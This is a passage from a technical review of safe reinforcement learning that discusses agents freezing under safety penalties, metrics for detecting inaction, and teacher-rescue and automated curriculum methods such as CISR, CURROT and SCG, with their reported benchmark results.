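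### An agent that became cautious and recovered

Final scores cannot show whether an agent went through a frozen phase during training, but HASARD also records where agents go as they train. Tomilin and colleagues published heatmaps of PPOPID's movement on the easiest level of Remedy Rush over 100 million steps. Each map combines the 1,000 most recent episodes.

At first the agent moved at random and often ran into walls. It then learned to cross the whole map and collect items greedily, at a high cost. To bring the cost within budget, it restricted its movements and became overly cautious. Later it widened its range again, without help from a teacher or a sequence of easier tasks, and settled on a policy with high reward and acceptable cost.

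This is good evidence that caution can be temporary, but the agent had several advantages. Its budget was positive, so the multiplier could fall while the agent was being careful. Unlike the beginner in the worked example, it had also learned to collect items before it became cautious. HASARD's listed settings start the adaptive multiplier at zero, which in effect postpones the penalty briefly and gives the agent some practice first.

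### A sudden collapse in SafeLife

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* presents another set of sweeps on three tasks from SafeLife, a grid-based benchmark in which an agent can disturb patterns of living cells. The penalty applies to side effects, meaning damage to patterns that are not part of the task.

When the task was to remove patterns, the size of the penalty made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero. No intermediate penalty worked well, because safety improved only at penalties where performance had already declined. The break-even calculation predicts this kind of abrupt change for an agent that has not learned a safe way to do the task.

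The other two tasks failed differently. In pattern creation, agents could achieve fairly high reward or few side effects, but never both. Weights & Biases scored them with the formula

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length / 1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores zero, and every trained agent scored lower. In navigation, larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat, but the agents did not learn at any setting to go through sturdy patterns instead of fragile ones. Raising a penalty can therefore leave an agent active and still unsafe.

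### What final reward and cost can hide

Reward and cost together can sometimes rule out freezing. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, PPOSauté earned a reward of only 1.17, but its cost was 3.50, so it was still walking into harmful items. When both are close to zero, the interpretation depends on the task.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe-learning algorithms and plain PPO on simulated robots, with ten seeds and a cost budget of 25. In the hardest version of one task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five of the constrained methods finished with rewards of 0.0 or 0.1 and costs between 1.1 and 1.6, while plain PPO got a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. The five methods used almost none of their budget and appear to have frozen.

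However, a robot standing on all six feet would incur cost at every step and collect a bonus for staying upright. Falling over ends the episode and stops both. Totals this low therefore suggest that the robot fell early, although confirming this would require episode lengths. The benchmark's summary counts all five results as safe because their cost is below 25.

Penalties can also distort the reward figures. In another CRAX task, a robot arm earns reward for being close to a target, and the reward formula cannot give a negative value. Yet when the penalty in PPOSauté rose from 1 to 20, the published reward fell from 24.8 to −135.3. The published figure probably includes the penalty, so the fall does not show that the arm did less.

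Newer safety metrics still don't reliably identify inactive agents. CRAX adds a measure of cumulative violation, on which an agent that never moves would get a perfect score in most tasks. It also measures how early in training an agent earns reward, but a frozen agent would score as low as one that tries and fails. *CSPO* measures how often an agent breaks its constraint, how quickly it recovers and how much reward it keeps while recovering. An agent that stays frozen throughout the measurement period has no violations to recover from, so the last two measures don't apply.

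### Counting inaction directly

Studies of driving and crowd navigation have more direct measures. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines a frozen rate for cars crossing a junction:

frozen rate = 1 − collision rate − success rate

A car counts as frozen if it neither crashes nor arrives within 25 seconds. In left turns and straight crossings, the frozen rate was at most 2.2 per cent for every algorithm, while the four comparison methods crashed in 11.6 to 38.4 per cent of episodes. These low frozen rates are weak evidence about sparse rewards, because the reward at each step subtracts the squared distance to the destination and so penalizes waiting. The paper suggests that the comparison methods drove fast in left turns to avoid accumulating this penalty.

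*TASC* (2026), a study of service robots in crowds, calls running out of time "the standard proxy for freezing" and reports it separately from collisions. It simulates 10,000 environments in parallel and counts only the first episode in each. Counting every episode would make freezing look rarer than it is, because an environment where the robot crashes after two seconds could contribute ten episodes in the time a frozen robot contributes one.

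A robot can time out because it stood still or because it got lost, so *HiCrowd* (2026) also measures the percentage of time steps at which the robot's speed is zero. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) uses average speed as an indirect sign of hesitation in groups of vehicles. It also reports collisions per 100 metres travelled, so a vehicle cannot improve its safety record by driving less.

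Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, go further and make reaching the goal part of the constraint. Their agent must have at least a required probability of reaching it without entering an unsafe state. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the agent minimises a running cost such as battery use. A policy that stays at the start fails the requirement wherever the task is achievable. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent may still settle near the start if it gets a learning signal only on reaching the goal, so their method also gives it feedback along the way.

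These measures need some adaptation for benchmarks like HASARD. Remedy Rush has no finish line, so skilled and frozen agents both use the full 60 seconds, and timeouts don't distinguish them. On its harder levels the lights go out periodically, and standing still in the dark can be a sensible way to avoid harmful items. In Collateral Damage the agent cannot move, so inaction means not firing.

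## Experiments with a teacher that rescues the learner

The agents in HASARD received penalties without a teacher to help them. Turchetta and colleagues tested a method called Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning (CISR), in which a teacher rescues the student before an accident and decides when to make its rescues less forgiving.

### How the teacher learns a curriculum

The teacher starts with a fixed list of interventions. It learns which ones to use, in what order and when to switch, by training one student after another:

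1. The teacher picks a curriculum, which consists of a sequence of interventions and a rule for each switch.
2. A new, untrained student practises under the first intervention for a fixed number of steps.
3. The teacher measures the student's average return and how far its rescues exceed the tolerance. If the return is high enough and the excess is low enough, the teacher switches to the next intervention. Otherwise the student practises for another period under the same one.
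4. At a switch, the student keeps its policy and value networks and continues from there.
5. When its training time runs out, the student attempts the original task without help. Its average return becomes the score of the curriculum.
6. The teacher uses all the scores so far to pick a curriculum for the next student.

A curriculum with at most K switches has K + 1 interventions and two thresholds per switch, so 3K + 1 numbers describe it completely, or seven for two switches. The teacher searches over these numbers with GP-UCB, a form of Bayesian optimisation. GP-UCB fits a statistical model to the scores, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested curriculum. It then tries the curriculum with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the prediction plus a margin for uncertainty. The method suits problems like this one, where each trial takes a lot of computation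 because it means training a whole student.

A rule based only on safety would promote a student that stands still. Also requiring the student's return to exceed a threshold prevents this, provided the search has not set the threshold too low.

### Frozen Lake

The first test was a 10 by 10 grid with a goal and many lakes. The student moves in its chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips sideways. It earns 6 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 on every other step. Falling into a lake ends the episode. Each student trained for 110,000 steps, in 11 periods of 10,000.

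The teacher had three interventions. Two were soft resets, which moved the student back one step and allowed 0.1 rescues per episode. The third was a hard reset, which returned the student to the start and allowed no rescues. The hard reset and one soft reset acted when the student was next to a lake, and the other soft reset acted from two squares away.

Turchetta and colleagues compared the optimised curriculum with each intervention on its own, with no teacher, and with a "bandit" teacher from earlier work, which follows a fixed rule for trying out interventions on each student. They trained ten students under each curriculum and ran the whole procedure with three random seeds. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, is the reward lost to step penalties divided by 0.01.

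| Teaching | Success without teacher | Training failures | Return | Implied steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0 | 5.368 ± 0.025 | 39 |
| Soft reset, one square away | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 0 | 4.839 ± 0.065 | 26 |
| Soft reset, two squares away | 0.827 ± 0.027 | 0 | 4.669 ± 0.168 | 29 |
| Hard reset | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0 | −0.222 ± 0.013 | 22 |
| Bandit teacher | 0.574 ± 0.049 | 0 | 3.077 ± 0.288 | 37 |
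| No teacher | 0.768 ± 0.028 | 3,075.6 ± 492.1 | 4.329 ± 0.160 | 28 |

The optimised curriculum began with a soft reset and later switched to the hard reset. The hard reset produced no successes on its own, but it helped to produce the best students in the experiment once they knew the way to the goal. This is good evidence that the order of the stages matters.

Under the hard reset alone, a new student has to cross the map without touching any square next to a lake. If a route takes 20 steps and each step carries a 20 per cent risk of a rescue, the chance of completing it is 0.8²⁰, or about one in 87, and every failed attempt sends the student back to the start. A soft reset only makes the route longer, so the student can still reach the goal by chance and learn from the reward.

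Soft resets have the opposite weakness. A mistake barely sets the student back while the teacher is there, but it ends the episode once the teacher has gone. By the first safety proposition, a student that stays within its tolerance of 0.1 rescues per episode should fall into a lake in at most 10 per cent of episodes when alone. These students missed the goal in 15 and 17 per cent of episodes, which suggests that they never learned to stay within that tolerance, unless many of those episodes ran out of time.

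The bandit teacher does not learn from earlier students, so it used up part of the 110,000 steps trying the interventions again on each new student.

The students without a teacher learned a sensible policy, but slowly, and they fell into a lake about once every 36 steps over all of training.

### Whether the hard-reset students froze

The student probably did not freeze, even though it had a success rate of zero and no training failures. At a loss of 0.01 per step, its return of −0.222 corresponds to episodes of about 22 steps, the shortest in the table. If the student had stood still, its episodes would have lasted much longer, unless a time limit ended them.

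Turchetta and colleagues list only two ways for an episode on this map to end, reaching the goal or entering a lake. The standard versions of the game also have a time limit, which is 100 steps on the 4 by 4 map and 200 on the 8 by 8 map, according to Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* documentation. If a limit of 100 steps also applied here, at most 22 per cent of episodes could have reached it, because otherwise the average episode length would be higher. With a limit of 200, at most 11 per cent could have reached it.

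A much shorter limit, of about 22 steps, is unlikely. The optimised students' episodes averaged 39 steps. A repeat of the experiment gave hard-reset returns of −0.295 on the same map and −0.140 on another, which imply episodes of about 30 and 14 steps.

Most of these students therefore probably walked into a lake soon after the teacher left. They had learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid danger. A stuck penalty is also unlikely to have frozen them, because a student that had learned to avoid every rescue would have been safe on its own.

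The penalty was light in any case, because the student's algorithm capped the multiplier at 0.5, while reaching the goal earned a reward of 6. An attempt that ends either at the goal or in a lake is worth making if it succeeds more than about 8 per cent of the time, even before counting the 0.01 per step that an idle student loses. The untaught students therefore had little reason to freeze, so Frozen Lake is a good test of whether rescues help a student explore safely, but a weak test of whether they prevent freezing under a heavy penalty.

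### Lunar Lander

In the second test, the student lands a spacecraft on the Moon. It can fire one of three engines or do nothing. The terrain changes in every episode and the student cannot sense its height above the ground, so the only reliably safe place to land is a flat pad in the centre.

Both interventions stop the craft and move it to safety. Above the pad, they react to speed and tilt. Elsewhere, they keep the craft inside an invisible funnel that leads down to the pad. The narrow funnel makes the pad easy to find but keeps the student from exploring much of the sky. The wide one is closer to the real task and harder to learn in. The optimised curriculum started with the narrow funnel and switched once to the wide one.

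Turchetta and colleagues then used this curriculum, without retuning it, on two other kinds of student. One had noisy position sensors, with a typical error of 2.5 per cent of the pad's width, and trained for longer. The other had a network with one hidden layer instead of two. Each entry below gives the success rate without the teacher, then the average number of training failures.

| Teaching | Standard student | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
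|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 89.2% / 1.7 | 83.4% / 2.6 | 92.1% / 1.9 |
| Wide funnel only | 79.2% / 3.5 | 78.8% / 4.2 | 72.2% / 3.5 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.7% / 0.9 | 63.2% / 1.8 | 81.7% / 1.3 |
| No teacher | 88.5% / 1,251.0 | 86.0% / 1,695.8 | 94.5% / 1,175.0 |

The curriculum cut training failures by a factor of more than 600 in every column. A few failures remained, so these interventions do not meet the conditions for guaranteed safety during training. Compared with training without a teacher, the success rate was about the same for standard students and two to three percentage points lower for the others.

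The optimised curriculum made training safer, but once its students were alone, they crashed slightly more often than untaught students in both settings. With noisy sensors, they crashed in 13.2 per cent of landings, against 10.8 per cent for the untaught students. With the smaller network, the figures were 5.1 and 4.5 per cent.

Unlike Frozen Lake, this task has an explicit time limit, so timeouts give some direct evidence about inaction. Landing attempts that neither succeeded nor failed had timed out. Subtracting successes and failures from 100 per cent gives a timeout rate of 3.1 per cent for optimised students with noisy sensors and 2.8 per cent for those with the smaller network. The highest rate in the experiment was 8.8 per cent, for students with the smaller network that trained only with the wide funnel.

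These low rates are weak evidence about sparse rewards, because the student earns extra reward for moving towards the pad, and Turchetta and colleagues subtracted 100 whenever an episode timed out. They added the time limit because the rescues made it hard for beginners to reach a natural end to the episode. A student that learned to hover under the teacher's protection would have received this large penalty, so the reward already discouraged freezing.

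### What the teacher costs

The figures for the optimised curriculum exclude the students on which the teacher practised. In Frozen Lake, the teacher trained ten students on random curricula and another 20 during the search. At 110,000 steps each, these 30 students took 3.3 million steps before the first student in the table began. That adds 330,000 steps per student if the finished curriculum goes on to teach ten students, which is three times the student's own training, or 33,000 if it teaches 100.

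Lunar Lander required far more training. Results varied so much between students that the teacher evaluated each curriculum on ten of them. It tried four initial curricula and ten more during the search, training 140 students for a total of 210 million steps.

The 140 practice landers may not have crashed much during training. If they failed as often as the taught students in the table, 0.9 to 3.5 times each, they would have failed about 130 to 490 times in total, compared with 1,251 times for a single untaught student. A designer who wanted just one lander might therefore still have fewer crashes by training a teacher first, but it would take vastly more time.

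The teacher scored its finished students in the original task without protection. To measure final performance in Lunar Lander, Turchetta and colleagues ran each student alone for 200,000 steps. A trained lander needs 150 to 250 steps to land, and about one landing in ten fails, so a test of that length causes roughly 100 failures per student, which the training figures do not include. The general framework allows for a special intervention that protects students during evaluation, which would be essential on real equipment.

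Conference reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues also questioned the resources the method needs. One pointed out that the results did not show the first 30 to 100 learners. The reviewer also suspected that, with only one or two switches, a simple rule might do just as well, and suggested switching at regular intervals as a comparison. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that the teacher learns across students, but still wondered whether many of the possible curricula would perform well, which would make the search easy.

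### A simple reset that did better

Sextro and Loos tested this suspicion in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*. They repeated the Frozen Lake experiment, added a slightly larger map and tried two rules that need no trained teacher. The first always moves the student back a fixed number of steps. The second starts with short resets and lengthens them during training. On the original map, the best version of the second rule moved the student back one step in the first four periods, two steps in the next four and three after that. They trained ten students with each method.

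| Teaching | Success, original map | Success, larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reset (6 steps back, 8 on the larger map) | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| Resets that lengthen over time | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Trained teacher | 0.743 | 0.879 |
| Soft reset, one step back | 0.820 | 0.597 |
| Bandit teacher | 0.659 | 0.398 |
| No teacher | 0.641 | 0.741 |
| Hard reset | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The fixed reset, which has no stages, performed best on both maps. A setback of six steps probably works because it penalizes a mistake without wiping out all the student's progress. In this task, one well-chosen rescue can therefore replace the sequence from forgiving to strict. On the original map, the trained teacher even did worse than the plain soft reset, which was one of its options.

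The comparison somewhat favours the simple rules, because Sextro and Loos tested fixed resets of one to nine steps and report the best, which differed between the maps. Finding the best number also requires training students, although the rule has only one number to tune instead of seven. Their trained teacher reached 0.743, while the original reached 0.960, which suggests that the result of training a teacher varies between implementations.

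Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, avoid the need for practice students by adjusting the safety budget while a single agent trains. They consider their approach better when little is known about a new task, and CISR better when a curriculum can carry over from another task. The Lunar Lander results support their advice about CISR, at least for students that differ only in their sensors or networks.

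### The rescues have to exist already

CISR can only choose among interventions it is given. Turchetta and colleagues cite aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance as examples of systems that already work almost perfectly. They concede that designing an intervention may take some local knowledge of how the environment behaves, although the teacher needs none.

Two reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues thought this assumption too strong or poorly justified. One asked how a designer who does not know the dynamics could find a set of trigger states that surrounds every danger. The same reviewer noted that many of the rescues amount to teleporting the student. A program can stop a simulated spacecraft in mid-air and set it down elsewhere, but nothing can do this for a real lander.

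In their own experiments, Sextro and Loos similarly found it easier to define a safe reset than to define when to use it. On a grid, the designer can count squares from the nearest lake. In a car-racing game where the agent sees only images, it is much harder to say which situations should trigger a rescue.

Choosing trigger states too cautiously can also make the goal impossible to reach. This can happen on the larger map when the teacher steps in two squares away from every lake.

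### A guide that explores for the student

A rescuer can also be a policy learned beforehand. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a "guide" in a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. They train it on the cost alone, without the reward of the real task, so the same guide can help students with different goals.

Yang and colleagues reward the guide for the distance it covers at each step, to keep it from standing still. For comparison, they trained another guide without this reward to act as randomly as safety allowed. It was also safe, but it explored a much smaller area, and its students needed more practice to find good policies.

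The student begins each episode in control. At the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for actions the guide would likely choose. The multiplier on the safety cost sets the size of this bonus, so the guide's influence is strong while the student is unsafe and fades as the student improves.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten seeds on three simulated navigation tasks, and it stayed within the safety budget throughout training on all of them. The only other method to do so had an expert that already knew the target task. Two standard safe-learning algorithms, which started from scratch, broke the constraint early in training on every task and never became safe on the hardest one.

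The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, show why the student and guide need to share control. When only the guide acted, training was safe but the student did not learn a good safe policy. The student ended up safe when it acted alone, but it broke the constraint early in training. Training the pre-trained policy further on the real task did not work well either, and sometimes made matters worse.

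In the method with the expert, returns were high throughout training because the expert replaced the student's actions whenever they differed too much from its own. The student never became safe on its own, so returns measured under an expert's protection can be misleading. The guided student, by contrast, learned to act safely without its guide.

Instead of the ready-made interventions that CISR uses, this approach needs a safe place to train the guide, whose behaviour must carry over to the real task. Yang and colleagues do not count the guide's training in their results, just as the Frozen Lake table omits the teacher's practice students. The method needs a safety budget above zero because the guide steps in after the first violation, whereas a CISR teacher acts before one. The navigation tasks reward the student for getting closer to the goal, so it is unclear how well a guide would help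 with a sparse reward.

### Teachers that withdraw gradually

In two studies from 2026, the teacher hands over control more gradually. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of a guide to lane changing on a simulated motorway. Its teacher also learns to drive without the task reward, from a bonus for moving. The teacher takes over when the safety cost passes a threshold, which adapts to how safely the student has driven recently.

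Crashes fell by 75 per cent and average speed rose by 6.9 per cent compared with a standard method that uses an adaptive multiplier. The higher speed matters because a car can also avoid crashes by driving very slowly. However, the student earns reward for speed at every step, so it had little incentive to stop in this task.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever a robot strays too far from standing upright. The curriculum gradually enlarges the permitted region during training, while the recovery controller stays the same.

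A rescue can last many steps, and a learning algorithm that treats the rescuer's actions as the student's own will adjust the policy in the wrong direction. Daneshmand and colleagues' main contribution is to leave those steps out when calculating which of the student's actions to encourage, while still counting the reward that followed. They prove that this removes the error for the student and rescuer as a pair. A separate part of the method lets the student imitate the rescuer, but only where the rescue succeeded.

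With ten seeds per robot, the rescue method reduced falls in training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on the three robots compared with plain PPO, and its final reward was as good or better. The second robot, a four-legged one called Ant, was the hardest case because 8.7 per cent of rescues ended in a fall. The method still reached the required performance with every seed, while none of the five comparison methods reached it with any seed.

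Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery controller already exists and stays on after training. In CISR, by contrast, the student must eventually manage alone. Leaving the controller on suits a robot that can keep running it after training, but high reward and few falls then reflect both the learned policy and the controller.

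## Experiments with automatically generated task sequences

A rescuing teacher must be able to interrupt an episode and move the student. A less intrusive way to stage training is to only choose the task before each episode starts. The context specifies the task. In navigation, it might consist of the goal's position and the tolerance, which is how close the agent must get to succeed. A nearby goal with a large tolerance is easy even for an agent that moves at random.

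The agent observes the context, so it can learn a single policy for the whole family of tasks. The designer specifies a target distribution, which is the frequency of each context in the real problem. An algorithm then generates a sequence of easier distributions that leads to the target.

### Moving the tasks towards the target

In *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) describe CURROT, a method that treats generating a task sequence as a transport problem. A distribution of tasks is like a heap of earth spread over a map of all possible contexts. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other under the most efficient plan. CURROT uses the version that squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root.

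Suppose that all goals start next to the agent and the target is 10 metres away. If every goal moves to the 5-metre mark, the remaining Wasserstein distance is 5 metres. If half the goals move to the target and the other half stay where they are, the distance is √(0.5 × 10²), or about 7.1 metres. The measure therefore favours tasks of intermediate difficulty over a mixture of very easy and very hard ones.

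Distance alone is not enough, because the curriculum must also wait for the agent to improve. Earlier methods required a minimum average return, which a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks can satisfy. CURROT applies the minimum to every task it uses:

minimise W(p, target) subject to R(π, x) ≥ r for every context x in p, and W(p, current) ≤ ε

Here p is the next distribution of tasks, W is the Wasserstein distance, R(π, x) is the average return of policy π in context x, and r is the return threshold. The second condition keeps each move small because CURROT has to estimate the agent's return in untried contexts from its results in similar ones, and these estimates are less accurate for contexts further from those the agent has tried.

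Klink and colleagues tested CURROT on tasks without safety costs. In one, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. All 20 runs with CURROT produced a good policy. Training directly on the target task succeeded only in the runs where the agent collected enough rewards early on.

In a 20 by 20 maze with a long wall, the final return depended on how the designer measured the distance between goals. It averaged 0.62 over 20 seeds when distance was the length of the shortest walking path, but zero when distance was a straight line. Goals on opposite sides of the wall can be close in a straight line, so the curriculum had moved goals to places near the previous ones that required a very different route.

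### When intermediate goals land on hazards

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called safety-maze to show that hazards can mislead a curriculum in the same way as walls. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal in a corridor along the top. The direct way up leads through a hazardous area, where the agent incurs a cost of 0.25. A longer, safe route runs along the bottom and up the right-hand side. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal, and the safety budget is zero.

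CURROT starts with goals near the agent and moves them towards the top corridor. It ignores cost, so it places many of the goals in the hazardous area. An agent that runs straight to such a goal gets there quickly and earns a return high enough to meet CURROT's threshold.

The learning algorithm, however, penalises the agent for entering the area, so the agent either goes in anyway and learns an unsafe route, or stays out and fails the task. Koprulu and colleagues call this a misalignment of objectives, because the curriculum selects tasks based on reward while the learner must first satisfy the cost constraint.

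This conflict matters for freezing because the curriculum is supposed to provide early successes. When a goal lies deep inside a hazard and the budget is zero, no permitted policy can reach it, so the agent is right to stay out. Such intermediate tasks can teach the agent not to try, even though it could reach the final goal safely.

### Adding a limit on cost

Koprulu and colleagues' own method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), adds a condition to CURROT:

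C(π, x) ≤ c for every context x in p

C(π, x) is the agent's average cost in context x, and c is a cost threshold. Every task must now be one where the agent does well and stays reasonably safe. A beginner may not meet both thresholds anywhere, so SCG first searches for suitable tasks. It keeps a buffer of contexts that count as successful, and changes the definition of success over three phases:

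1. **Low-cost tasks.** A context counts as successful if the agent's cost there is no higher than the median in the buffer. SCG generates new tasks around the successful ones, with more weight on those with the lowest cost. The phase ends when the median cost falls to c or below.
2. **High-reward tasks.** A context now counts if the agent's return is at least the median in the buffer, and SCG favours those with the highest return. The phase ends when the median return reaches r.
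3. **Approach to the target.** A context must satisfy requirements on both return and cost. SCG moves the distribution towards the target, much as CURROT does.

The emphasis can shift gradually. In safety-push, one of the test tasks, the first phase began with all of the weight on cost. Over ten curriculum updates, cost's share fell to 75 per cent and reward's rose to 25 per cent.

SCG leaves the agent's learning algorithm and safety budget unchanged. The threshold c only determines which tasks the agent sees. It was 0.25 in safety-maze and 1 in the other two main tests, although the budget was zero in all three. SCG could therefore offer tasks in which the agent still committed some violations, which the learning algorithm penalised.

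As in CISR, the requirement on return keeps a frozen agent from passing the first switch, which it would otherwise do immediately. Koprulu and colleagues set r to 0.6, which in safety-maze must refer to a success rate, since the return there is never positive. The requirement does not teach a frozen agent to move, so SCG also needs tasks in which a little movement is enough to succeed.

Goals with large tolerances provide such tasks. The safety-maze map is 18 units wide, and the tolerance can be up to 5. SCG began with high-tolerance goals along the bottom, moved them up the safe right-hand corridor while reducing the tolerance, and then spread them along the top. Some goals lay inside walls or hazards, but their tolerance was large enough for the agent to reach them from outside.

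### Tests on three navigation tasks

Koprulu and colleagues ran ten seeds in safety-maze and five each in two more realistic simulations. In safety-goal, the agent drives a car to a goal using distance sensors. In safety-push, it pushes a box to the goal on a map with hazards in the middle and a dead end that can trap it. Training lasted between 1.5 and 3 million steps. Every method used PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive-penalty algorithm called PPOLag in HASARD, with a budget of zero.

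They compared SCG with eight alternatives. One trained directly on the target tasks. Five were existing curriculum methods:

- CURROT.
- SPDL, an older relative of CURROT that sets a threshold on average return.
- PLR, which replays tasks where the outcome differs most from the agent's predictions.
- GoalGAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty.
- ALP-GMM, which favours tasks where the agent's performance is changing fastest.

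The last two were modified versions of CURROT. One replaced the return threshold with a cost threshold, and the other subtracted cost from return and set a single threshold on the result.

The main measure of safety during training was constraint violation regret:

regret = sum over training episodes of max(0, C − d)

C is the current policy's average cost on the tasks in the current curriculum, and d is the safety budget. With a budget of zero, regret is the total expected cost. The paper presents its results mainly as plots, so the table below summarises them using the accompanying text and appendix. Success and final cost refer to the target tasks.

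| Training | Safety-maze | Safety-goal | Safety-push |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCG | 100% median success, zero cost | Highest median success, zero cost, lowest regret | 100% median success, zero cost, lowest regret |
| CURROT | 100% success, zero cost, but high regret | Lower success | Success close to SCG's, but higher regret |
| CURROT with cost threshold only | Success varied widely, regret similar to SCG's or lower | Similar success but less reliable, regret similar | Success close to SCG's, but higher regret |
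| CURROT with cost subtracted from return | High median success but some failed runs, regret similar or lower | Unstable success, regret similar | Success close to SCG's, but higher regret |
| Directly on target | Lowest regret, but success in only some runs | Similar success but less reliable, high regret | Success close to SCG's, but high regret |

The other four curriculum methods generally did worse. In safety-maze, all of them failed on the target tasks. The overall pattern was the same in a fourth environment, safety-passage, where SCG had the highest success and lowest cost.

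An average over target tasks could hide failures on particular goals, so Koprulu and colleagues also tested SCG's final policies across a grid of goal positions at the smallest tolerance. The policies succeeded without incurring safety costs everywhere except at some goals just above the hazards in safety-goal.

The two modified versions of CURROT show why SCG keeps separate thresholds for return and cost. An agent that stays still meets any cost threshold, so a cost threshold alone does not ensure learning. When the curriculum subtracts cost from return, a high enough return can offset violations. The curriculum also cannot use this combined score to favour safe tasks first and rewarding ones later.

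Safety-goal is a weak test of learning from rare rewards because its reward is dense. Koprulu and colleagues think this is why direct training did better there than in their other environments. Safety-maze is more informative, since the agent's reward stays the same until it reaches the goal.

### Low regret from agents that fail

Training directly on the target led to the lowest regret of any method in safety-maze, but it did not reliably produce agents that reached the goal. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that direct training can make agents conservative.

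This fits the earlier break-even calculation, because a beginner almost never reaches the distant target goals, and with a zero budget the plain update rule never lowers the penalty once it has risen.

However, Koprulu and colleagues do not report distance travelled, so it is unclear whether these agents froze or wandered around the safe corridors. In at least one of the ten direct runs, the agent also learned to reach the goal safely, so the curriculum made success more reliable but was not necessary for it.

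These failures also limit the claim that SCG has the lowest regret. In safety-maze, this is true only among methods that achieved both zero cost and the highest success rate. An earlier workshop paper by Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2024), *Prioritizing safety via curriculum learning*, states that SCG did not have the lowest regret there. The restriction is reasonable because an agent that never moves has no regret. But it leaves only CURROT to compare with SCG, and CURROT had the third-highest regret of the nine methods.

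Regret also depends on which tasks the agent practised, so a curriculum can reduce it by keeping the agent on easy tasks, even if the agent would be dangerous on others. Koprulu and colleagues therefore also calculated regret using the cost that each policy would have incurred on the target tasks. By this measure, SCG's total was the last to level off in safety-maze. An agent released from the curriculum halfway through could still have been unsafe, despite its good record in training.

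By the end of training, the total had levelled off and SCG's agents reached the target goals consistently. This is encouraging evidence that the curriculum prevented freezing, because the budget had been zero from the start and no stricter stage remained. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how long the agents kept training after their tasks reached the target distribution.

Direct training was also unreliable with other learning algorithms. In safety-push, Koprulu and colleagues trained agents directly on the target tasks with CPO and two related methods, PCPO and FOCOPS. All three had high regret and failed to find an optimal policy in several runs.

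### Which phases matter

Koprulu and colleagues tested four reduced versions of SCG in safety-push, with five seeds each. The version without the high-reward phase had median regret as low as the full method's and reached 100 per cent success only slightly later.

Removing the low-cost phase affected safety more clearly. Median success was still as high as with the full method, but regret was somewhat higher and the final policies violated the constraint in several runs. Removing the gradual change of emphasis also raised regret slightly but did not reduce median success.

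The version that skipped both search phases and began with the approach to the target learned most slowly, had the highest regret and was the only one with a lower median success rate. This version still had SCG's limit on cost, so the limit is not sufficient by itself. Early in training, the algorithm also needs a way to find tasks that meet both thresholds.

The paper concludes that putting safety first reduces violations but slows learning unless SCG also includes the high-reward phase and the gradual change of emphasis. The ablations support the claim about violations better than the claim about speed. No version kept the low-cost phase while removing both other components. Removing either one alone made little difference to speed, and the slowest version had no low-cost phase.

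SCG is also sensitive to its settings. In safety-push, the standard version changes emphasis over ten curriculum updates. Using five or 20 updates lowered success and made regret more variable. Of the weightings tested, regret was highest when cost and reward ended up with equal weight in the first phase.

Lowering the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduced regret in some runs, but it made results more variable and led to unsafe final policies in several. This may be because the stricter threshold excludes tasks the agent needs in order to learn to avoid hazards.

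A designer may therefore have to search for good settings in each new environment. Koprulu and colleagues chose some of their settings by trying several combinations. The published regret covers only the final runs, so it excludes violations by agents trained during this search.

### What the designer has to provide

SCG only requires that the designer can set the context at the start of each episode, for example by moving the goal or changing its tolerance. It doesn't need a rescuer or a list of trigger states, but nothing stops the agent from entering a hazard once the episode has begun.

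The initial tasks must already be fairly safe. Otherwise, SCG may need many updates to find safe ones, and the agent commits violations in the meantime. The family of tasks must also contain a safe path from easy goals to hard ones. All the test environments had such a path, because Koprulu and colleagues designed them so that an agent could reach the target goals at zero cost.

SCG gives no guarantee on total regret. Koprulu and colleagues suggest combining it with a learning algorithm that does guarantee safety during training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) addresses a related problem by generating training scenarios in a sequence intended to improve guarantees that a policy is safe with high probability.

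### Waiting until the agent is ready

A simpler method fixes the tasks in advance and automates only the decision of when to move to the next one. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) arranged six practice tasks by hand before a target task in which the agent must get past hazards to a goal. The safety budget was 5. The agent moved to the next task after enough training periods in which it completed the current task and kept its expected cost below a set multiple of the budget.

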